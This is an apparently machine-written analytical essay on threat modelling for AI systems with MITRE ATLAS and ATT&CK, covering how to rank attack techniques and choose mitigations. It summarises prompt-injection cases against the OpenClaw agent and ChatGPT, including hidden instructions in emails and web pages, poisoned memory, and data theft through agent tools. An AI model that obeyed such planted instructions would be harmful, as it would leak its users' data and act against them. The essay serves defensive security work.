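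If the ATT&CK and CAPEC catalogues were both complete, they would contain the same links between them. *Towards automation of threat modeling based on a semantic model* (2021) counted 157 links from ATT&CK to CAPEC and 148 from CAPEC to ATT&CK. Combining the two gave 204, so 101 links were in both catalogues and 103 were in only one. About half of the known links were missing from one of the catalogues, even though the same organisation maintains both.

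MITRE records each mitigation link in ATLAS only once, from the mitigation to the technique, so there is no second list that would reveal an omission.

Hemberg and O'Reilly (2021), in *Using a Collated Cybersecurity Dataset for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, examined the same two catalogues through BRON, a database that joins several public sources on threats and software flaws. BRON contained links for 157 of the 492,840 possible pairs between 666 techniques and 740 attack patterns, or 0.032%. Hemberg and O'Reilly accept that most of the other pairs would never make sense. However, they think it very likely that some real connections are missing, because about 74% of the techniques had no link to any attack pattern and skilled attackers try not to be noticed. They ask whether the data is absent because the connection does not exist or because nobody reported it.

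### Predicting the missing links

One way to fill gaps is to follow existing links. A known flaw in a product belongs to a general type of weakness, the weakness may appear in an attack pattern, and the pattern may correspond to a technique in ATT&CK. Following this chain connects the flaw to the technique, even though nobody recorded that link directly.

Each step can branch. *A Systematic Approach to Predict the Impact of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Using LLMs* (2025) reports a comparison by Simonetto and Bosch, who built a similar database with stricter conditions on the weaknesses. In one of their examples, BRON's links led to 84 techniques, while the stricter conditions led to two. An analyst could quickly check two suggestions, but a list of 84 would not be much help.

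A second approach trains a model to recognise pairs that belong together. Hemberg and O'Reilly did this with the names of techniques, attack patterns and related entries. They took the 157 known links and an equal number of unlinked pairs, tried 84 combinations of inputs and methods, and tested each a hundred times on data held back from training. The best combination classified about 80% of the test pairs correctly.

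That is a respectable start for a model given little more than titles. But half of the test pairs were real links, and hardly any pairs in the whole table are, so the model would be unusable there. If it accepted a fifth of the 492,683 unlinked pairs, it would propose roughly 98,500 links, nearly all of them false. A few of the unlinked pairs in the test may also have been real but unrecorded links, in which case accepting them would have been counted as an error.

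MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense faced this ambiguity when it built the Technique Inference Engine, a tool for analysts who have found signs of a few techniques on their network and want to know what else the intruder may have done. In *Technique Inference Engine*, Turner, Carenzo and colleagues (2025) explain that reports of attacks routinely leave techniques out. The victim may not have discovered everything, the analyst may be biased towards certain techniques, and some details may be confidential. An attacker may therefore have used a technique even if the report doesn't mention it.

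The 6,236 collected reports mention techniques 43,899 times, or about seven times per report. The table of these mentions has a row for each report, a column for each technique and a 1 wherever the report mentions the technique. Like the ATLAS table, it is almost entirely blank.

The method comes from online shopping, where a customer who hasn't bought a product may dislike it or may never have seen it. The model gives each report and each technique a short list of numbers. Multiplying the two lists together, number by number, and adding up the results gives a score *s* for that pair. Training adjusts the numbers to make this total as small as possible:

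(sum of (1 − *s*)² over the mentioned pairs) + *c* × (sum of *s*² over the blank pairs) + a penalty for large numbers

The first part pushes the scores of mentioned techniques towards 1. The second pushes the scores of blanks towards 0, with a strength set by the weight *c*. With *c* = 1, every blank would count as proof that the technique was absent, and the model would learn to repeat the omissions in the reports. With *c* = 0, blanks would have no effect, and the model could do well by scoring every pair 1. Turner and colleagues tried nine values between 0.0001 and 0.7. The best was 0.001, so a blank counted for a thousandth as much as a mention.

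They also tested a method that makes a weaker assumption, that a technique mentioned in a report should rank above one that is not. It makes no assumption about whether the unmentioned technique was really absent.

A fifth of the data was held back to measure how many of the hidden techniques appeared among the model's top suggestions.

| Method | Found in top 20 | Found in top 50 |
|---|---|---|
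| Most common techniques, same list for everyone | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| Weighted blanks | 40.4% | 62.6% |
| Ranking | 40.0% | 65.8% |

The model beats a fixed list of popular techniques by only about six percentage points in the top 20. The fixed list does well because a few techniques are very common, with the most common one appearing in a third of all the reports. The test is also unavoidably limited because the hidden techniques all come from the reports. If the model suggests a technique that the attacker used but nobody recorded, the test counts it as a mistake, even though the tool is meant to find such techniques.

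Turner and colleagues give one example, a breach of MITRE's own NERVE research network. From four observed techniques, the tool suggested six others that had been part of the breach. This is encouraging, but it is a single case they chose as an illustration.

The Technique Inference Engine predicts which techniques occur together, not which mitigations work against them. The same mathematics could be applied to the 3,737 mitigation–technique pairs in ATLAS, but there are two difficulties. First, with only 199 links to learn from, a model would tend to suggest the most popular mitigations for every technique, and in ATLAS those are guardrails and red-team testing. The second and more serious difficulty is that 28 techniques have no recorded links. Training would push all the model's numbers for these techniques to zero, so every mitigation would get the same score, and the model could not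 suggest any for the techniques that need suggestions most.

For those, a model has to use the text, as Hemberg and O'Reilly's did. It might match AML.T0093 to the similar technique for planting instructions in websites and suggest guardrails for both. An engineer would then have to check whether the suggestion makes sense for the system. In a team's own copy of the matrix, separate entries for "linked", "considered and rejected" and "not yet considered" help keep the next person from assuming that an unreviewed combination was rejected.

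## Narrowing the matrix to one system and ranking the attacks

Suppose a clinic uses a commercial language model to run a chatbot that can read patients' emails and change their bookings, while a bank trains its own model to spot fraudulent payments. Both would start from the same 101 techniques in ATLAS, but they face different attackers and have different things to lose. Before looking at mitigations, each team has to diagram its system, set aside the techniques that can't affect it, and rank the rest.

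### Drawing the system

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat Modeling with ATT&CK* starts with a diagram of how data moves between the parts of a system. The team marks the parts and flows whose failure would stop the organisation from doing its work, then looks for techniques an attacker could use against them.

The diagram should also show trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass from people or systems that the team trusts less to ones it trusts more. One of the two worked diagrams in *AI Threats*, a No Starch Press book chapter on threat modelling, shows a service whose users reach the model only through an interface. A request goes from the user's browser to the interface, which checks the user's credentials and passes the request either to a text generator or to a searchable store of documents. The browser counts as low trust, the interface as medium trust,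 and the model and databases behind it as high trust.

The other diagram shows an organisation that, like the bank, trains its own model. It adds a service that collects training data, a notebook where engineers experiment, third-party code libraries, the saved model file, and a guarded server that administrators use to reach the live system. The main boundary runs between experimentation and production.

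Trust should depend on who wrote the data rather than whose server holds it, so the "high trust" label on the databases would be a mistake for the clinic. Its document store is in the most trusted zone but contains emails from strangers, which the model reads.

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that acts across a user's files, messages and accounts. MITRE (2026) found that it stored web pages, users' commands and the output of third-party add-ons in its memory in the same way, with no record of how far to trust each. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a draft that its community maintains, includes in its scope the agent itself, the gateway that authenticates users and routes messages, the connections to services such as WhatsApp and Slack, and the marketplace for add-ons.

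### Removing what cannot apply

ATLAS gives each technique one or more platform labels: Predictive AI, Generative AI, Agentic AI and Enterprise. The bank could keep the predictive and enterprise techniques and drop those that apply only to agents, as long as no agent can reach the fraud system. The clinic needs the enterprise techniques as well as the generative and agentic ones. MITRE labels Search Open Technical Databases as Enterprise only, so filtering for just generative and agentic AI would remove it, even though an attacker might well begin by reading what the clinic has published about its chatbot.

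The next filter is the attacker's access. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems*, by Armstrong Foundjem and three colleagues at Polytechnique Montréal, describes four kinds of attacker:

| Attacker | Access |
|---|---|
| Member of the public | The model's public interface only |
| Collaborator | The interface and some inside knowledge, such as a sketch of the model's design |
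| Insider | The full code and training pipeline |
| Supply-chain attacker | A library, container or other component that the system depends on |

A team should remove a technique from the matrix only if no earlier step in an attack could make it possible. A member of the public can message the clinic's chatbot but can't edit its code. If they could trick the chatbot into revealing an administrator's key, however, they would gain an insider's access, so the team should keep the techniques that require it.

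Which attacks are relevant also depends on who runs the model. In *MITRE ATLAS*, Penha criticises the catalogue for leaning heavily on traditional machine-learning attacks, such as poisoning training data or reconstructing it from a model's answers. Penha argues that many of these are "entirely out of scope" for an organisation that only builds on a commercial language model, and that defending against them is the provider's job. The matrix can then seem overwhelming to a small team.

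Here is how the two organisations might treat five techniques.

| Technique | Clinic | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data poisoning | Raise with the provider | Keep |
| Training a proxy model on the victim's answers | Raise with the provider | Keep: a fraudster could practise on the copy |
| Prompt injection | Keep | Remove: the model doesn't follow written instructions |
| AI Agent Tool Invocation | Keep: the chatbot can change bookings | Remove: the model has no tools |
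| Search Open Technical Databases | Keep | Keep |

Penha's criticism applies more to the controls than to the risk. If someone poisons the provider's model, the clinic's patients still get the bad answers. MITRE kept this kind of attack on its list for OpenClaw, which relies on language models that others supply, and noted that the agent did nothing to validate them. The only mitigation it listed was to control access to stored models and data, which someone who rents a model can't do. The clinic can still ask the provider how it protects its training data, or switch providers, so it helps to record "raise with the supplier" as a third outcome alongside "keep" and "remove".

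The answers also change when the system changes. If the clinic started fine-tuning the model (training it further on the clinic's own examples), data poisoning would become the clinic's problem too.

### Maturity labels

Once the irrelevant techniques are removed, the most convenient way to sort the rest is by their ATLAS maturity label. "Feasible" techniques have worked only in research. MITRE labels a technique "Demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. The ATLAS website now has a filter for these labels, which Cunningham and Dotter present as a way to prioritise emerging and mature threats.

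The label records the strongest evidence for a technique, so one incident is enough for "Realized" and further incidents don't change it. It also doesn't measure harm. Acquire Public AI Artifacts, which covers downloading publicly available models and data sets, is "Realized". In MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw, breaking out of the agent's container and destroying data through its tools were only "Demonstrated", so a team that prepared only for realized techniques would overlook both.

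A parent technique can also have a higher label than some of its sub-techniques. Search Open Technical Databases is labeled "Demonstrated", as is its sub-technique about preprint repositories, but its other two sub-techniques are labeled "Feasible".

### Frequency

Frequency seems a better guide to what an attacker will do next, and in conventional security a few techniques dominate. *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (2024) counted how often threat reports mention each technique in ATT&CK. Fifteen of the 594 techniques and sub-techniques accounted for 33.2% of the mentions, and sixty accounted for 66.2%. A team could therefore work on most of the reported activity by starting with about a tenth of the catalogue.

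Such a list is based on past data, though. The same study found 21 techniques that were infrequent but becoming more common, seven of them under Defense Evasion, and recommended that organisations investigate them and deploy countermeasures. Only two techniques were both very frequent and becoming more common.

The reports also omit many techniques. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* combined 22 public sources of statistics and found that a third of the techniques and 85% of the sub-techniques did not appear in any of them. Some of these may be rare or hard to detect, and analysts may have recorded some sub-techniques only as the parent technique.

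ATLAS had only 33 case studies in September 2025, while the Technique Inference Engine draws on thousands of reports. With so few cases, one prolific research group can move a technique several places up a ranking based on case counts.

### Position in the attack path

An attack on the clinic might start with hidden instructions in an email, or with a patient typing instructions into the chat window. Either way, the attacker must get the chatbot to call its booking tool to change an appointment. The tool call is a choke point that a team could miss if it scored each technique separately.

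*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) argues for assessing whole attack paths instead of single threats. Each threat has conditions that must hold before it can happen and others that hold afterwards, so an analyst can chain threats together until they reach an attacker's goal. The approach is meant for the early stages of a project, when nobody yet knows enough about the system to predict the details of an attack.

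The ranking gives a rough order at best. Three quite different attacks score 7.5 for one of the attacker's goals: taking over a user's session, taking over the model's session and copying the model. The paper attributes such ties to deliberate modelling choices. A team would still need some other way to break the ties.

The paths are also only as accurate as the diagram. If the clinic forgot to include administrators' direct access to the database, the chatbot's tool call would look like the only way to change bookings, but an attacker with a stolen administrator's password could change them without using the chatbot.

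### Harm to the organisation

No catalogue can supply this signal, because the damage a technique does depends on where it is used. A leaked conversation might embarrass a shoe shop, but at the clinic it could expose a patient's diagnosis.

*ISADM* (2025) multiplies a technique's harm by its frequency, so a rare but catastrophic technique can rank alongside common ones. In its example of the breach at the credit bureau Equifax, the techniques that passed the cut-off score included exploiting a public-facing application, planting a web shell (a script that gives an attacker remote control of a server) and using valid accounts. Simple denial of service did not pass, because it had little to do with what the attackers did.

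The example benefits from hindsight, since the analysts already knew how the attackers got in. The formula also multiplies by frequency, so a technique with a frequency of zero scores zero however much damage it could do. For a new kind of system, where nearly every frequency is zero or one, this would hide the attacks that nobody has reported yet. A team could avoid this by giving every technique a small minimum frequency.

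*FRAME* (2025), a framework for scoring attacks on machine-learning systems, ranks the attacks on a particular system and passes the top five to a language model, which writes a scenario for each based on how the organisation uses the system. A clinic manager can probably picture and judge the harm better from "someone cancels every appointment on Monday" than from a score. But an attack in sixth place gets no scenario, even if one would have shown that its score was too low. It may be better to ask managers what they fear most before calculating the scores.

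### A published formula and a worked example

The best-documented attempt to combine several signals is *Top ATT&CK Techniques*, a 2022 project from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense with a calculator that lists ten priority techniques for an organisation. It scores each technique from 0 to 1 on three components, which the Center's *Top Attack Technique Methodology* explains.

- **Prevalence** is the number of times that defenders have seen the technique, with older sightings counting for less. Because a few techniques are far more common than the rest, the Center suggests giving the top tenth a score of 1 and measuring the others against the score at which that tenth begins.
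- **Choke point** depends on how many techniques can come immediately before this one in an attack, and how many can come immediately after it.
- **Actionability** depends on how many public detection rules and security controls exist for the technique.

The last two components convert each count into a value *u* between 0 and 1. Counts at or below a lower cutoff get 0, counts at or above an upper cutoff get 1, and those in between rise in a straight line. Actionability is then a weighted sum:

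actionability = *w*₁ × *u*(detections) + *w*₂ × *u*(mitigations)

The Center's cutoffs are 0 and 100 for detections, and 0 and 55 for mitigations. According to the Center's *Understanding the Spreadsheet*, one mitigation is worth two detections. One more detection adds *w*₁/100 to the score and one more mitigation adds *w*₂/55, so *w*₂/55 has to be twice *w*₁/100. The weights must also add up to 1, which gives about 0.48 for detections and 0.52 for mitigations. Up to the cutoffs, the formula reduces to:

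actionability = (detections + 2 × mitigations) / 210

The choke-point score gives equal weight to each technique that comes before the one being scored and each that comes after it. If both lower cutoffs are zero, the score is the total number of these techniques divided by the sum of the two upper cutoffs.

This example uses two invented techniques, A and B. It assumes that the top tenth for prevalence begins at 1,000 weighted sightings, and that the upper cutoffs for the number of techniques before and the number after are both 20.

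| | Technique A | Technique B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 800 / 1,000 = 0.80 | 600 / 1,000 = 0.60 |
| Choke point | (6 + 6) / 40 = 0.30 | (20 + 16) / 40 = 0.90 |
| Actionability | (90 + 2 × 45) / 210 = 0.86 | (10 + 2 × 5) / 210 = 0.10 |
| Total, all three weighted equally | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Total, choke point weighted at half and the others at a quarter | 0.56 | 0.62 |

Technique A ranks first with equal weights, and B ranks first if choke points are weighted more heavily. CrowdStrike, a security company that sponsored the project, says the three components have different weights but gives no figures, so both sets of weights in the table are illustrative. Anyone using the calculator should vary the weights and check whether the top ten stays the same.

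Actionability is the most debatable component. B scores lower on it because few defences against B exist. The Center argues that effort spent on such techniques brings diminishing returns. Its example is rootkits, malicious programs that hide deep in an operating system, for which it found no detections or mitigations in its sources. It accepts that some organisations may care about rootkits as much as anything else, and it lets users choose which defences to count.

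Ranking attacks by actionability helps a team decide what to do next, but it is a poor measure of danger, especially in ATLAS, where some links between attacks and mitigations are unrecorded. It would move the planting of malicious prompts down the clinic's list because ATLAS lists no mitigations for it. It is safer to rank the attacks by danger first and then consider which defences are available.

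The inputs need caution too. Microsoft describes the prevalence data as 1.1 million sightings of 184 ATT&CK techniques between April 2019 and July 2021, before most companies had chatbots. The Center couldn't tell whether a technique had become more common or defenders had become better at spotting it. Its analysts found the choke points by reading reports and judging what could come before and after each technique, a method the Center calls "highly subjective". The inputs also include no measure of damage, which Microsoft lists among the possible improvements.

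A team that adapts the formula to ATLAS would therefore have to replace most of the numbers. It can keep the idea of separate, visible components, which lets colleagues argue about one judgement at a time.

### The OpenClaw investigation

In February 2026, MITRE tried a simpler way to find choke points, using four reports about OpenClaw published within ten days of each other.

| Date | What researchers did | What it made possible |
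|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the internet | Reading stored credentials and taking full control inside the agent's container |
| 26 January | Hid a malicious prompt in a "skill", an add-on that users download | Running code on a user's computer |
| 1 February | Made a web link that changed the agent's settings when a user clicked it | Running commands outside the agent's sandbox |
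| 3 February | Put hidden instructions in a web page for the agent to read | Sending the agent new commands from a remote server |

MITRE matched the events in each case to ATLAS techniques and combined the results into a single graph of attack paths. Recurring techniques included direct and indirect prompt injection, AI Agent Tool Invocation and changes to the agent's configuration. MITRE proposed concentrating on the most frequent techniques, which Sundar (2026) calls "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on" in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*. It also proposed using the techniques' maturity as a proxy for how likely they are in practice.

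The three methods are sensible priorities for an agent like OpenClaw, because an attacker has to get instructions to the agent and the agent does its damage through tools. But all four cases were discoveries or demonstrations by researchers, so they can't show what adversaries rely on. There are also so few cases that a fifth could change which techniques look common.

Blocking a technique that appears often in a graph won't necessarily stop the attacks, either. The researcher who found the exposed interfaces got credentials from OpenClaw's configuration file and also gave the agent instructions through its chat window. Defending only against prompt injection would probably have left those credentials exposed.

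MITRE's table of mitigations also shows that two of the signals can conflict. Changing the agent's configuration was one of the common techniques, and in the one-click attack it could switch off the step where a user confirms the agent's actions. Yet the table lists its mitigations as "Still Under Investigation". The technique would therefore rank near the top by its place in the attack path but near the bottom by actionability.

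The table lists guardrails and restrictions on tool calls that involve untrusted data as defences against Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application, which appears to be an earlier name for the technique of planting prompts. MITRE had evidently thought of both defences by February, so a team has good reason to use them to fill the blank for that technique in its own copy of the July file.

### What a larger sample shows

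Four cases may be too few. Tidjon and Khomh collected more in 2022, and they repeated the work on a larger scale in December 2025 as part of a team with Foundjem as first author.

The later study, *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems*, gathered 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. A language model, ChatGPT-4o, helped extract techniques, weaknesses and stages of development from more than 300 articles. Five kinds of attack emerged as dominant:

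- "gradient-based obstinate attacks", a group of methods that use a model's own mathematics to find damaging inputs
- MASTERKEY, an automated method of jailbreaking chatbots
- poisoning in federated learning, where several parties train a shared model without pooling their data
- hidden backdoors in diffusion models, which generate images
- attacks that improve step by step by asking a model to compare candidate outputs

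They fell most heavily on the initial training of models and on their use afterwards.

None of the five is among the common techniques in the OpenClaw cases. The clinic would get very different priorities from MITRE's four cases than from these 93 threats, and at least two of the five, poisoning in federated learning and backdoors in image generators, are irrelevant to its chatbot. The difference comes largely from what went into each sample. Research papers supplied 59% of the 93 threats, so the result depends a good deal on what researchers were working on.

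The classification also needs checking. The study lists convolutional neural networks, which are common in image recognition, among the most targeted models and gives GPT-2 as an example, but GPT-2 is a language model with a different design called a transformer.

The effect of the sources is easier to see in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022), which uses 89 scenarios, 15 from ATLAS, 60 from the AI Incident Database and 14 from research papers. Only 13 of the 60 database entries involved any technique from ATLAS or ATT&CK, and merging similar entries reduced these to eight. The study's tables list the techniques for those eight records and for the 14 papers. The comparison below counts some of these techniques in each group.

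| Technique | In 14 research papers | In 8 incident records |
|---|---|---|
| Craft Adversarial Data | 12 | 2 |
| Evade ML Model | 8 | 3 |
| Establish Accounts | 0 | 2 |
| Cost Harvesting | 0 | 5 |

Crafting inputs that fool a model appears in nearly all the papers but only twice in the incident records, both times in experiments on Tesla's Autopilot by Tencent researchers. Cost Harvesting appears in five of the eight incidents and in none of the papers. Tidjon and Khomh used it for incidents as varied as a $35 million bank fraud with a cloned voice and the theft of $50 million in cryptocurrency.

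Eight records are too few for a reliable percentage, and some are barely relevant. The search used the word "attack", so it picked up a report about a military drone that attacked soldiers in Libya. Tidjon and Khomh reasoned that an Indian political propaganda app might use a model such as GPT-2, and on that basis they added the technique of creating a proxy model. Even so, the contrast is large enough to suggest that papers are a poor basis for estimating what criminals do.

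### Why demonstrations dominate, and what they are good for

ATLAS labels each case study as an incident or an exercise, and a team that uses the case studies to rank techniques should count the two groups separately. The ChatGPT case, the Claude Code Action case, the reverse shell on Hugging Face and the four OpenClaw cases were all the work of researchers.

Researchers have good reasons to prefer attacks that are new enough to publish, legal to test and possible for others to reproduce, such as an altered image that fools a public model. Fraud with a stolen password meets none of these conditions, and the bank that lost the money may prefer not to discuss it. Security companies also have an interest in studying popular products, so a burst of attention to one agent can produce four cases in ten days while another agent with the same flaws has none.

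Counting only real incidents would remove this bias but introduce another, because many attacks go unreported and new techniques have had little time to cause reported losses. Demonstrations provide evidence about the attacks that such a count would miss. MITRE published its OpenClaw analysis six days after the last of the four cases, and the one-click flaw already had an entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities. A company running OpenClaw could act on this information without waiting for a victim to report an attack.

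Demonstrating an attack gives good evidence that it can work but little evidence of how often it will happen. One convincing demonstration of hidden instructions in an email should be enough to put prompt injection on the clinic's list, and twenty more on similar chatbots shouldn't move it much higher. Its position should depend mainly on how much the chatbot could harm patients and how many attack paths run through the same step. The clinic can then rank techniques that are otherwise close by how often they occur in real incidents.

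## Choosing a set of controls

Once a team has ranked the attacks on its system, it has to choose a set of mitigations. The five mitigations linked to the most techniques may not make the best set of five, because they may all protect against the same techniques. There are four common ways to choose, and each needs more information than the one before.

| Method | What the team needs to know |
|---|---|
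| Count the linked techniques | The catalogue's links |
| Keep adding the mitigation that covers the most new techniques | The links, and how many mitigations the team can manage |
| Weight techniques by risk and divide by cost | Also how likely and how harmful each technique is, and what each mitigation costs |
| Cut the attack paths | Also the order of the steps, and how reliably a control stops each one |

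### Counting links

The simplest score for a mitigation *m* is the number of techniques linked to it:

count(*m*) = |*T*(*m*)|

Here *T*(*m*) is the set of techniques that the catalogue links to *m*, and the bars mean the number of items in the set. Leaving out sub-techniques, these mitigations come first in the July 2026 ATLAS file:

| Mitigation | Linked techniques |
|---|---|
| Guardrails (M0020) | 18 |
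| Controlling access to models in production (M0019) | 16 |
| Red-team testing (M0035) | 16 |
| Limiting public information (M0000) | 10 |
| Limiting queries (M0004) | 10 |
| Controlling access to stored models and data (M0005) | 10 |
| Logging (M0024) | 9 |

A team can make this list in a few minutes, but the list doesn't account for overlap between controls. Production access control covers seven of the ten techniques linked to query limits, and guardrails cover an eighth. A team that has both would cover only two more techniques by limiting queries.

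The overlap also affects the total number of techniques covered. Three mitigations tie for fourth place, so a team that wants five has to pick two of the three. Depending on which two, the five cover 43, 47 or 49 techniques.

### Adding the most new techniques

The second method looks for the *k* mitigations that together cover the most techniques, which mathematicians call the maximum coverage problem. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical in a large catalogue, so people usually build the set one mitigation at a time. If *C* is the set of techniques covered so far, the next pick is the mitigation with the largest

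gain(*m*) = |*T*(*m*) \ *C*|

where the backslash means "leaving out those already in". This is called a greedy method because it always takes the largest immediate gain. It gives the following result for all the techniques in ATLAS, again without sub-techniques.

| Pick | Mitigation | New techniques | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guardrails | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | Controlling access to models in production | 14 | 32 |
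| 3 | Limiting public information | 8 | 40 |
| 4 | Controlling access to stored models and data | 6 | 46 |
| 5 | Logging | 5 | 51 |

Five of the 37 mitigations therefore cover 51 of the 71 techniques that have a direct link, or about half of all 101 techniques. Covering the other 20 linked techniques would take at least eleven more mitigations.

Logging is a questionable fifth choice, since it may only show the team that an attack has happened. Without it, four mitigations tie for fifth place, each covering four more techniques: restricting which software libraries can load, vulnerability scanning, and the two on agent permissions. Any of them brings the total to 50 of 69 techniques. The full count was 71, but two techniques have no mitigation other than logging. The choice among the four depends on the system. The clinic, whose chatbot is an agent, would choose one of the permission mitigations.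 A company that downloads models from the internet would probably choose scanning.

The result also depends on what the team counts. If each sub-technique counts separately, red-team testing overtakes guardrails, by 33 links to 23.

### How good the greedy choice is

A greedy method can miss the best set. Suppose that mitigation A covers techniques 1, 2, 4 and 5, B covers 1, 2 and 3, and C covers 4, 5 and 6. The greedy method picks A first because it covers the most techniques, and adding either B or C then brings the total to five. B and C together cover all six.

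There is a limit to how badly it can do. Say the best set of *k* mitigations covers *B* techniques, and the greedy method has covered *c* so far. The best set then covers at least *B* − *c* techniques that the greedy set lacks. Those are shared among *k* mitigations, so at least one of them would add (*B* − *c*)/*k* or more, and the greedy pick adds at least as many. Each pick therefore closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap, and after *k* picks

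coverage ≥ (1 − (1 − 1/*k*)^*k*) × *B* > (1 − 1/*e*) × *B*

where *e* is about 2.718. The greedy set always covers more than 63% of what the best set of the same size would.

For five picks, the greedy method is guaranteed to cover at least 67% of the best possible total. Its set covers 51 techniques, so the guarantee only shows that the best total is at most 75, which isn't useful for ATLAS because there are only 71 techniques to cover. Checking the alternatives directly shows that no set of five covers more techniques than the greedy set. Once the first three picks are in place, no other pair adds more than eleven techniques, and no set of five that leaves out any of those three covers more than 49.

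The guarantee applies only to the number of techniques covered. It can't make up for a missing link or for a mitigation that doesn't work.

### Whether limiting public information belongs in third place

Limiting public information comes third because it is the only mitigation linked to eight techniques. Six are Reconnaissance techniques, such as searching a company's websites and research papers. One is under Resource Development, and the last is working out how an agent is configured.

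An attacker who emails hidden instructions to the clinic can skip nearly all of this, because they only need to guess that a chatbot reads the mail. The bank gains more from keeping the design of its fraud model private, because a criminal will then find it harder to build an accurate copy to practise on. Even for the bank, though, stopping someone from altering the model matters more than stopping them from reading a research paper.

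Rahman and Williams (2022), in *An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques*, found almost no conventional security controls against this kind of preparation. Of the 17 ATT&CK techniques under Reconnaissance and Resource Development, only one had a linked control. They considered controls for these tactics practically infeasible because attackers work on their own equipment, and advised organisations to limit the sensitive information available to outsiders. ATLAS includes the same advice but lists it as a mitigation for eight separate techniques, which makes it look like a major defence.

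Weights can correct this. Let *w*(*t*) be the risk from technique *t*, usually its likelihood multiplied by the loss it would cause, and let *c*(*m*) be the cost of the mitigation. The team then picks the mitigation with the highest

score(*m*) = (sum of *w*(*t*) over the newly covered techniques) / *c*(*m*)

and repeats this until it runs out of money.

With equal weights and no costs, this is the same as the greedy method. At the third pick, limiting public information adds eight techniques to those already covered, and controlling access to stored models and data adds six. Limiting public information therefore loses third place if the team gives each of its eight techniques less than three-quarters of the normal weight. At a quarter of the normal weight, it drops to a tie for eighth.

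Costs may bring it back. The table compares three candidates for the third pick, using invented costs in days of staff time.

| | Limiting public information | Access to stored models and data | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| New techniques | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Weighted gain, with the eight at a quarter each | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Cost in days | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Weighted gain per day | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.63 |

Limiting public information comes first here because having someone check publications before release takes little effort. That is a better reason to put it first than the number of research methods that MITRE happens to list separately.

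Ranking mitigations by risk removed per day of work can also go wrong when time is short. Suppose a team has ten days. One mitigation takes one day and removes two units of risk, and another takes all ten and removes fifteen. The first has the better ratio, but choosing it leaves nine days, too few for the second, so the team removes two units instead of fifteen. It should compare the greedy set with the best single mitigation that fits in the ten days.

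### Partial protection and double counting

All the methods so far treat a technique as covered once it has one linked mitigation. If that mitigation stops only half of the attempts, a second one is still useful. A team that has tested its controls can estimate the remaining risk instead:

remaining risk = sum over all techniques of *w*(*t*) × (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × …

Each *r* is the share of attempts at that technique that one of the chosen controls stops. For a technique with a weight of 10, one control that stops half the attempts leaves a risk of 5, and a second that independently stops half of the rest leaves 2.5. Adding the second control would not change simple coverage.

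The formula requires a measured success rate for every control against every relevant technique, and ATLAS doesn't provide any. A team could start with rough guesses for the ten techniques most dangerous to its system, then see whether changing the guesses changes which controls it chooses.

Techniques that form one attack all lead to the same loss, so counting that loss for each technique overstates the risk, a problem that is harder to fix with better numbers. If the theft of patients' emails would cost the clinic £100,000, and the attack uses five techniques, giving each technique the full £100,000 makes the risk look like £500,000. Mitigations that cover several steps of one attack then look more valuable than they are. To avoid this, the team has to look at how the steps combine.

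### Covering one attack on ChatGPT

The ChatGPT attack described earlier, in which researchers hid instructions in an email, is ATLAS case AML.CS0066. MITRE records twelve steps, which involve ten distinct techniques if tactics are ignored, because the attack uses the agent's tools twice for general access and twice for data collection.

Three of the ten techniques have no linked mitigation: writing the malicious prompt, preparing a server to receive the data, and planting the prompt in the inbox. Red-team testing and logging together are linked to the other seven, so coverage alone would favour them. But the table omits both because neither stops an attack unless someone acts on the results.

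| Technique in the attack | Linked mitigations, without testing and logging |
|---|---|
| Hiding the prompt from the user | Guardrails |
| Indirect prompt injection | Input and output validation |
| Poisoning the agent's memory | Memory hardening |
| AI Agent Tool Invocation | Ten, including guardrails, validation and user confirmation |
| Collecting data through the agent's tools | Two on agent permissions, tool permissions, segmentation |
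| Jailbreaking | Guardrails, written guidelines, safety training |
| Sending data out through the agent's tools | Seven, including validation and the two on agent permissions |

The first three rows have only one option each, so any complete set must include guardrails (M0020), validation (M0033) and memory hardening (M0031). Those three leave only data collection uncovered. Adding permissions for privileged agents (M0026) would cover it, bringing the total to four mitigations.

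Any of the other three in that row would too. MITRE describes M0026 as a mitigation for agents that have special privileges or serve several users. ChatGPT was acting for a single user, so M0027, which limits the agent to its user's permissions, fits better. Neither would necessarily have prevented the theft, because the user was allowed to read their own inbox and had asked ChatGPT to do so.

If sub-techniques inherit their parents' mitigations, as in ATT&CK, guardrails also cover indirect prompt injection, and three mitigations are enough without validation. But the attack and the defence are the same under either rule, so a team shouldn't cancel work on validation because of how a catalogue handles inheritance.

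### Cutting the attack paths

The case file also records which step leads to which. After ChatGPT reads the email and follows the hidden instructions, the attack splits into three branches.

| Harm | Steps after ChatGPT follows the instructions |
|---|---|
| Data theft | Tool invocation → collecting mail → getting around the limit on web addresses → sending the data out |
| Spread to other people | Tool invocation → collecting contacts' addresses → sending them the malicious prompt |
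| Poisoned memory | Changing what ChatGPT remembers |

The theft and the spread both depend on the tool-invocation step, so a control that reliably blocks that step would stop both. It would not remove the poisoned memory, which ChatGPT can acquire before it uses the tools. In the researchers' demonstration, the false memories contained instructions to save sensitive information from later conversations and to fetch a particular email written by the attacker. These instructions lead ChatGPT back to the tool-invocation step, so the team would need the control in every later conversation until someone removed the memory.

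In general, the team looks for the cheapest set of steps *K* that interrupts every path:

minimise the sum of *c*(*s*) over the steps *s* in *K*, so that every path from the attacker to a serious harm includes at least one step in *K*

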